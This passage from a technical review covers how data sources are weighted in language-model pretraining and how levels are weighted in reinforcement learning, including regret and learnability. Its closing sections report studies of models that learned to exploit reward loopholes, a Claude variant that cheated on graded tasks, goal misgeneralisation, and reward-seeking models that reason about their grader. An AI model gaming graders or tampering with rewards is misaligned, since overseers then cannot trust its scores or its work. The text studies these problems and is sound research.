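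Each source is an environment, and developers usually apply the weights by sampling. Weights can lose their effect in a network that fits every example, but a large language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times and cannot fit it perfectly, so the weights still matter. A full training run is too expensive to repeat for many sets of weights, so most methods choose the weights with small proxy models and then train a large model with those weights. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), where lower is better.

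### Worst excess loss

Group DRO gives the most weight to the source with the highest loss, which may simply be the least predictable one. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, first train a small reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and subtract its loss:

$$\min_f\;\max_q\;\sum_e q_e\left[\hat R_e(f)-\hat R_e(f_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Suppose a proxy model has a loss of 3.6 on chat logs and 1.5 on code, and the reference model has 3.5 and 1.2. Group DRO would give more weight to the chat logs, where the proxy's loss is higher, while DoReMi gives more weight to code, where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's by 0.3 instead of 0.1. This excess resembles the regret in the maximum-risk forests, but it is measured against a trained model instead of the best achievable one. DoReMi trains the proxy with Group DRO's update, averages the source weights over all steps, discards the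 proxy and trains the large model on text sampled with the average weights.

In practice, the program computes the excess for each token and replaces negative values with zero. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half the tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the source scores 0.25 rather than zero. The score therefore partly reflects how much the two models' losses differ on individual tokens.

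Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose how to weight the 22 sources in a corpus called the Pile, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using those weights. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a baseline model trained with the Pile's default weights, which the corpus's creators had set by judgement. It reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

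DoReMi raised the weight of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut that of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Loss still fell on all 22 sources, including arXiv, so training on one source must have helped considerably with others. DoReMi's score has no term for such effects.

The gain also depends on the baseline. On GLaM, a corpus with eight sources, Xie and colleagues found that DoReMi's first set of weights did no better than equal weights. They then retrained the reference model with DoReMi's weights and ran the method again. The second set did about as well as weights tuned on the test tasks.

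### Gradient alignment and held-out sources

DoGE uses the same score as Common Gradient Descent, $g_j\cdot\sum_i g_i$, which is high for a source $j$ whose gradient $g_j$ aligns with those of the other sources. Like DoReMi, it averages the source weights from the proxy model's training and uses them to sample text for the large model.

Fan and colleagues trained an 82-million-parameter proxy model and then 684-million-parameter models on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama with seven sources. Average perplexity was 15.8 with DoGE's weights, 16.5 with equal weights and 17.2 with DoReMi's. When DoReMi's small models trained for five times as long, perplexity with its weights fell to 16.1.

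They also held out each source in turn. When the target is known, the score becomes $g_j\cdot g_{\text{target}}$. The table gives the perplexity of 124-million-parameter models on the held-out source. The last column is for models trained with equal weights and with the target included.

| Held-out source | Equal weights | DoGE | Equal weights, target included |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 18.9 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
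| Books | 82.6 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| C4 (web text) | 89.6 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| CommonCrawl | 81.7 | 57.8 | 67.1 |
| GitHub | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 16.9 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| Wikipedia | 58.0 | 53.9 | 17.6 |

DoGE lowered perplexity by 7% to 29%. On books and the two web sources, it did better than equal weighting with the target source included. C4 and CommonCrawl are both web text, so each can largely replace the other. Wikipedia has no such substitute among the other six sources, and it had the smallest gain.

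These sources are not unseen in this reference's sense, because DoGE used text from the target to set the weights, and in language modelling the text itself supplies the correct answers. In a fairer comparison, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the target, so the baseline used target text too. DoGE's perplexity was still 2% to 22% lower.

### A graph of measured effects

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a directed graph to represent measured influence between skills. An edge runs from skill $i$ to skill $j$ if mixing in data for $i$ helps a model learn $j$ without increasing the total amount of data. For example, training on equal parts of Spanish question writing and three related skills gave a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than training on that skill alone.

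Testing every pair takes a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of skills. A cheaper version trains briefly on each skill and records how much the loss falls on the others. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge and $L_j$ the current loss on skill $j$, the weights are

$$q_i\propto\exp\left(\eta\sum_j A_{ij}L_j\right),$$

with the sum also taken over recent rounds. Suppose source 1 has edges of 0.3 and 0.1 to tasks $a$ and $b$, and source 2 has edges of 0 and 0.3. If both losses are 1, source 1 scores 0.4 and source 2 scores 0.3. If the loss on $a$ later falls to 0.5 and the loss on $b$ is 2, the scores are 0.35 and 0.60, so weight moves to source 2.

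Before the first round, the formula leaves out the losses and takes a softmax of $\eta\sum_j A_{ij}$. The sum is a form of degree centrality that adds up the strengths of outgoing edges only. It is based on measured benefits, whereas TRO's prior uses feature similarity and shortest paths.

Chen and colleagues used these starting weights to continue training a 3-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, with edges from the dataset's seven sources to a set of test tasks. After one billion more tokens, the model was more accurate than one trained with equal weights for three billion. In a second test, with 59 categories of training tasks and 12 different test categories, the full method had a lower loss than random or equal sampling on 11 of the 12. Both tests used the target tasks to measure the edges, so they support weighting by influence on known targets.

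The graph can also be uninformative. In Alpaca, a set of instructions divided by type, 97.4% of possible edges were present, and equal sampling lowered the loss by only 0.007 compared with random sampling. For legal texts divided by source, only 3.9% of possible edges were present, so most sources have no measurable benefit for any other.

### Leverage scores and centrality

Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Chameleon*, come closest to weighting language data by centrality. They average a small model's internal vectors over each source's text to get one vector $x_i$ per source. The matrix $\Omega$ holds the inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$, and the leverage score of source $i$ among $k$ sources is

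$$S_i=\left[\Omega(\Omega+k\lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{ii}.$$

The score $S_i$ is high if no weighted sum of the other sources' vectors can reproduce $x_i$, and low otherwise. For pretraining, the weights are a softmax of $1/S_i$, so sources that share much with the rest get larger weights.

Like TRO's data-driven prior, these weights come from similarities between the training sources' features, use a softmax and need neither losses nor a target. TRO's prior uses betweenness, which measures whether a source lies on paths between other sources. Leverage instead measures how easily the other sources can reproduce it, and needs no cut-off for drawing edges. In the example below, sources 1, 2 and 3 have vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with $\lambda=1/6$. The bottom rows add an exact copy of source 3.

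| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Copy of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness prior | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | |
| Leverage weights | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 | |
| Betweenness prior, with copy | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leverage weights, with copy | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Betweenness and leverage both favour the middle source at first. After source 3 is copied, betweenness moves weight to source 2, while leverage raises the combined weight of source 3 and its copy from 0.26 to 0.59, because each can reproduce the other. Overlap between sources may have had a similar effect on SlimPajama, where C4 and CommonCrawl received the largest weights, 0.25 and 0.20.

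Leverage also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If three sources have vectors at right angles, none can reproduce another. But if one vector is half as long as the other two, its source gets 0.69 of the weight when $k\lambda=0.5$. Chameleon divides the scores by a temperature, usually 5 to 10 in pretraining, which makes the weights more equal. At a temperature of 5, this source would get 0.40 of the weight.

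With an 82-million-parameter proxy and 1.2-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on 13 tasks was 41.5% for Chameleon, 40.5% for equal weights and DoReMi, and 40.4% for DoGE. Chameleon used no data from these tasks, so this is a closer test of unseen environments than the experiments with known targets. RegMix, which fits a regression to the results of many small training runs, scored 41.1% with 92% of its weight on CommonCrawl. Much of the gain may therefore come from replacing code and scientific papers with web text, which a simple rule could also do.

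For fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues reverse the preference and take a softmax of $S_i$, which gives more weight to distinctive, less central sources. These weights lowered average perplexity on seven languages to 8.58, from 9.43 with equal weights, and also did better than the weights designed for pretraining.

### Comparisons with simple proportions

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared existing weighting methods against equal weights on six combinations of SlimPajama's sources, using 160-million-parameter models. No existing method consistently had lower average perplexity than equal weights, and the worst result was 6.9 points higher.

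They trace the failures to the estimates of how sources affect each other. DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It all fit the rule

$$L_i^{\text{next}}=L_i-b\sum_j A_{ij}q_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the benefit to source $i$ from training on source $j$. DoReMi sets every entry between different sources to zero, DoGE uses products of gradients, and Skill-It uses its graph. Rules of this form described the real losses well, but the methods' values for $A$ were often far from the best-fitting ones. Aioli estimates $A$ during training and had lower perplexity than equal weights on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. All the test text came from training sources, so this says little about new ones.

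Later results favour tuned weights more, at least when the developers know the tasks. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Developers train small models on many mixtures, fit a separate curve for each task, $c_i+\exp(A_i\cdot q)$, and choose the weights that minimise the average predicted loss. They also cap each source's weight to limit how often its text repeats. With 1-billion-parameter models and 64 sources, the version that used the least compute did 11.6% better on the test tasks than natural proportions (each source's share of the corpus), and a version that used more compute did 12.0% better. A model trained on the best mixture matched the final performance under natural proportions in a third as many steps.

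### From small models to large ones

*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) states the assumption behind these methods: a mixture that does relatively well for a small model should also do relatively well for a large one. In the Olmix study, Chen and colleagues trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the small and large models' results was 0.73 when the small models had 1 million parameters and about 0.9 when they had 15 million or more.

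Small models can be a good guide to how large models rank data mixtures on one target, yet give no information about the ranking on a different target. In *Domain2Vec* (2025), the ranking of mixtures of two corpora was almost the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, but it varied greatly between validation sets. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports that small models ranked 55 mixtures well by their loss on CommonCrawl, but that the accuracy of such rankings depends on the chosen loss.

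Even when mixtures rank similarly across model sizes, the best mixture can change with size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that larger models do best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. Over a smaller range of sizes, a mixture that *MergeMix* (2026) found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model.

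Another obstacle is repetition, the subject of *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). Suppose a source holds 2 billion tokens and has a weight of 10%. A small run of 3 billion tokens uses 0.3 billion of them without repeating any, while a run of 100 billion tokens goes through the whole source five times.

A larger proxy model can produce worse weights. When Xie and colleagues used DoReMi to choose weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, that model's average loss was 1.40 with a 280-million-parameter proxy, 1.54 with a 1-billion-parameter proxy, and 1.64 with the default weights. They suspect this happens because the proxy is trained by multiplying losses by the weights, while the large model is trained on text sampled in those proportions. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) supports this explanation with a two-source linear model. In that model, giving each source its own learning rate, which is similar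 to weighting its loss, can produce a pair of losses that a shared learning rate cannot match with any sampling proportions.

Small models imperfectly predict which mixture is best for a larger model, so a prior on the weights can help. In the Olmix study, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best for 1-billion-parameter models. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the KL divergence from the sources' natural proportions gave a better mixture. This is evidence for the general form of TRO's objective, although the prior here is natural proportions rather than centrality.

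### Tasks left out of the choice of weights

The most recent tests include tasks that were not used to choose the weights. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) use a linear regression to estimate each source's influence on a target task. They first cap each source's weight so that the large model never repeats any text. For each small training run, they put the sources in random order and fill each one to its cap until the weights sum to one. For example, if sources 1, 2 and 3 have caps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the order is 2, 3, 1, their weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With many sources, most are either at their cap or absent. For the final mixture, they fill the sources in order of how much the regression estimates each one helps, starting with the most helpful.

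Earlier regression methods sample mixtures around natural proportions. With 288 sources, the caps made these mixtures so similar that the loss on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, varied only a fifth as much as with LinMix's sampling. That left little signal for a regression. With these sources, LinMix's 1-billion-parameter model scored 51.1% on science questions, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method and 43.6% for natural proportions.

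Baniecki and colleagues then trained 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens from 40 sources. They chose weights separately for common sense, code and mathematics, using 512 small models for each way of sampling mixtures. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the task used to choose the weights and on a similar task not used to choose them.

| | Natural proportions | RegMix | Olmix | LinMix |
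|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, common sense (used) | 63.2 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| PIQA, common sense (left out) | 76.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| MBPP, code (used) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| HumanEval, code (left out) | 21.3 | 21.3 | 24.4 | 28.0 |
| GSM8K, mathematics (used) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| MATH, mathematics (left out) | 16.2 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 26.6 |

LinMix did better than natural proportions on all three left-out tasks, and the gain on MATH was large. Its lead over Olmix on HumanEval was only six of 164 problems, and the two were level on PIQA. RegMix did worse than natural proportions on both mathematics tasks, including the one used to choose its weights. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

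Each left-out task tests the same kind of ability as the task used to set the weights, so it is only a mild case of an unseen environment. Performance on a more distant task could be worse with the same weights. For example, the mixture LinMix produced for HellaSwag gives mathematics and code less weight than natural proportions do.

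## Weighting environments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An environment here is a task or a level, such as a maze with its own layout, and its weight is how often the agent plays it. A designer with a level generator can produce as many mazes as needed and choose how often each one comes up, whereas hospitals and flood agencies must work with the environments they have.

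A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its expected return on level $\theta$, $V(\pi;\theta)$, is the average total reward per attempt, with later rewards usually counting for less. The simplest scheme is domain randomisation, the counterpart of ERM, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, often uniform, and maximises the average return. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) notes that this can be inefficient because many levels add little to the agent's learning. If an agent always solves 90% of random mazes and another 5% are impossible, only one attempt in twenty can improve it.

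### Replaying useful levels

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced a method, PLR, that returns more often to levels with a high estimated learning potential. The program stores levels that the agent has played, with a score for each. Before an episode, it either generates a new level or replays stored level $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=(1-\tau)\,\frac{1/\mathrm{rank}(S_i)}{\sum_j 1/\mathrm{rank}(S_j)}+\tau\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}.$$

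The highest score $S_i$ has rank 1, $c$ counts the levels sampled so far, and $C_i$ is the value of $c$ when level $i$ was last sampled. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this rule. Suppose three levels rank first, second and third, and the agent last played them 1, 2 and 7 draws ago. With $\tau=0.3$, their probabilities are 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. The third level has a higher probability than the second because its score is the oldest, and the agent has changed since that score was recorded.

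A common score is the size of the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $v(s)$ is the agent's own prediction of its future return from state $s$. A large error means that the prediction was wrong, so the agent may have something to learn. But if a level pays out at random, the errors stay large forever, just as mislabelled examples keep a high loss under Group DRO. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that the original PLR has no robustness guarantee.

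### Regret and impossible levels

The most direct way to apply worst-loss weighting would be to favour the level with the lowest return. This fails when some levels are impossible. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in a maze. It succeeds in 60% of attempts at one maze, but in a second maze, walls enclose the goal.

| | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret | Worst-return weight | Worst-regret weight |
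|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable maze | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Worst-return weighting trains the agent only on the impossible maze, where it can learn nothing. The criterion also can't rank policies, since every policy has a worst return of 0. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) note in *No Regrets* that adversaries that minimise the agent's return often generate unsolvable levels.

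Regret corrects this by comparing the agent with the best policy for the level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

This subtraction moves all the weight to the solvable maze. The same subtraction kept a hospital with noisy data from dominating training in the maximum-risk forests.

Computing regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed PAIRED, which estimates that return with a second agent. An adversary model designs a level, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Training rewards the adversary for raising this estimate and the protagonist for lowering it. Suppose solving a maze gives a return of 1 and failing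 gives 0. If each agent succeeds once in four attempts, the estimate is 0.75, which is correct because the maze is solvable. If neither ever succeeds, the estimate is 0, which is correct for an impossible maze but far too low for a hard, solvable one.

The adversary and the protagonist play a zero-sum game. At equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, which solves

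$$\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

No other policy has a lower maximum regret over the levels the adversary can produce. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* extends this guarantee to robust PLR, a version of PLR that updates the policy only on replayed levels and uses newly generated levels only for scoring.

The guarantee doesn't cover levels outside the generator's range, and training may never reach the equilibrium. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the goal is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent gets one try. Every policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 on one of them. The minimax criterion therefore ranks a policy with no regret on all other levels equally with one that has a regret of 0.4 on those levels.

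### Whether regret estimates track regret

PLR and its successors use cheaper estimates than a second agent. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the agent's predictions, averaged over the episode:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-v(o_t)\right)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$. Positive value loss (PVL) instead averages the prediction errors, counting only those where the outcome was better than predicted. Both scores depend on how accurate the predictions are. If an agent always solves a level but predicts a return of 0.7, MaxMC gives the level a score of 0.3, even though the agent's regret is zero.

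Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot finds its way to a goal using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate but not with learnability, their measure of how much the agent could gain from a level. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often got high scores.

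They define learnability as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. The factor $p$ is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. Learnability differs from regret, which on a solvable level with a reward of 1 is $1-p$ if discounting is ignored:

| Success rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
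| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

Even exact regret would have no linear correlation with learnability in this test, because learnability is symmetric around a success rate of 0.5 and the levels cover all success rates evenly. The lack of correlation is therefore not evidence that MaxMC fails to track regret. MaxMC's relation with success rate is better evidence, because a good estimate of regret should fall steeply as success rises, but it comes from one agent in one simulator. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts returns badly because it sees so little of its surroundings. Exact regret worked well in the settings where they could compute it.

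The paper's own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), selects levels by learnability instead of regret. With the default settings, it runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability. It then trains for 50 rounds, each using half levels from this set and half random levels, before selecting a new set. Each selection takes 10 million simulated steps, so the method needs a fast simulator.

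To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again. They did the second run because some levels come out worst in the first only through bad luck. In all four domains, SFL did significantly better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, which extends PLR by making random changes to high-scoring levels. In two of the domains, the researchers gave SFL fewer training updates so that it used no more computing time than ACCEL. In the version of JaxNav with several robots, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation. These tests measure robustness to rare levels within a familiar range, and the results may not hold for new kinds of level.

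### When an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent may handle a new level skilfully and still pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which training rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This is similar to a classifier relying on the background of a bird photograph, except that the agent's shortcut is a goal it can pursue competently.

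*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the choice of training levels can prevent goal misgeneralization. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as going to the cheese in most training levels. In a distinguishing level, the cheese is elsewhere, so going to the corner does not earn the same reward.

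Their first theorem concerns average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the optimum, so training that stops within $\epsilon\ge\alpha$ of the optimum may produce it. With $\alpha=0.01$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training, but the mouse may get nothing in deployment if the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem proves that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but not that training will find it.

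By the second theorem, a policy within $\epsilon$ of minimax regret is also within $\epsilon$ of the best return under any distribution of the levels. The agent here sees the whole level, so some policy has zero regret everywhere, and a nearly optimal policy has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on each level. The adversary can select a distinguishing level however rare it is. A prior based on centrality would probably give such a level little weight, since levels unlike the rest tend to lie at the edge of a graph.

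Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share needed for an agent trained with domain randomisation to pursue the intended goal.

| | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
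| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Robust PLR and ACCEL usually had the agent play distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them. With cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%. The best combination was ACCEL with the exact highest possible return for each maze, which a separate algorithm computed by solving the maze. It succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

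Designers can rarely solve every level in advance to find the best possible return. When ACCEL instead estimated it using the highest return the agent had achieved so far, the results were worse, and in the keys and chests environment they were worse than with domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels in that environment have many keys and few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, and the method underestimates the best possible return. MaxMC also relies on the highest return achieved so far, so it could make the same error.

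A method also can't replay a level that never occurs. When training had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL still learned the intended goal if its random changes could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test sampling by learnability, which might miss this problem. A mouse that always runs to the corner almost never succeeds on many distinguishing levels, so those levels have almost no learnability but a high regret.

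### Tasks for language-model agents

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software, with a program or another model grading the result. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay, describes the laboratories' bet that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving skills. The essay adds that some tasks are scarce because their environments are hard to copy. A thousand copies of an agent can work on identical copies of a code repository, but a real shopping site would block them, and building a replica takes a lot of labour. The training mixture therefore depends partly on which environments are easy to copy, much as ERM's weights depend on where data was easy to collect.

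The learnability rule has a close parallel here. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the average reward $R$ on a task rises at a rate proportional to $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the reward among several attempts at the same prompt:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ depends on the training recipe. If a task is pass/fail with success rate $p$, then $\sigma_R=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the square root of learnability. Tasks that a model always or never solves add nothing, and progress is fastest at a success rate of one half. With the constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains in the parts of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A rule like this can help developers choose tasks that raise reward quickly, but it doesn't show what else the model learns from them.

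Faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, put language models in four games with loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward, and found that they often learned to exploit the loopholes. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay, describes a larger test in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks too. It behaved no worse than the ordinary version on requests that involved no grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

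Training good behaviour in some fields can also improve it in fields the training material leaves out. OpenAI built realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields including health, law and engineering. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that when researchers added a small amount of this material to ordinary reinforcement learning, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved scores outside health, and training without health or science improved scores on health.

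### Variety and reward seeking

Training on many environments should favour behaviour that works in all of them, but that behaviour may not be what the designer intended. A simple equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps explain which traits spread. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $z$ changes in proportion to its covariance with reward:

$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt}\propto\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)$$

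Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The covariance between this reasoning and success is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the reasoning becomes more common even though it is not explicitly rewarded. The covariance would be 0.05 if half of the attempts included the reasoning, and zero if none did, in which case it could not spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this pattern in a small simulated policy. A trait that was positively correlated with reward but had no effect on it became more common, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer.

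Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded and acts to score well.

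Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes split evenly across its environments, and a trick that works in only one environment takes 100 episodes to learn. With 10 environments, the model can practice each trick for 1,000 episodes and learns them all, but with 1,000 environments it has only 10 episodes per trick and learns none. In both cases, all 10,000 episodes give the model practice at a strategy that works in every environment.

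*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, works this out in a toy model where each attempt either involves reward seeking or relies on a skill specific to the environment. The rarer reward seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to outcompete the specific skills, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reward seeking raises success on average at the start and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The toy model also treats the two kinds of skill as independent, but a model that reasons about its grader still has to be able to do the task. One reader replied that if reward seeking depends heavily on the specific skills, training may not favour it, since improving those skills directly would be easier.

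Direct evidence on reward seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of a training run, that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more, and Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compare different amounts of training, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety. Testing it would take several runs of equal length with different numbers of environments.

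The argument from variety also applies to strategies the designer wants, such as reading instructions carefully and doing arithmetic, which are useful in many environments too. Variety alone therefore doesn't favour reward seeking over them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward seeking as one of several motivations that training may favour, none of them certain to arise. The number of environments matters less here than whether some of them give a lower reward for pursuing the wrong goal.

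Moving the cheese in the maze does this, because the reward still depends on reaching the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in levels that distinguish the goals. This assumption fails for reward seeking, because a model that seeks reward and one that pursues the intended goal behave differently when the grader is wrong, for example when a software test accepts a fake solution. The reward seeker scores higher in that environment, so regret computed from the grader's scores favours it, and giving the environment more weight strengthens the wrong goal. The designer would first have to correct the grader or drop the environment.
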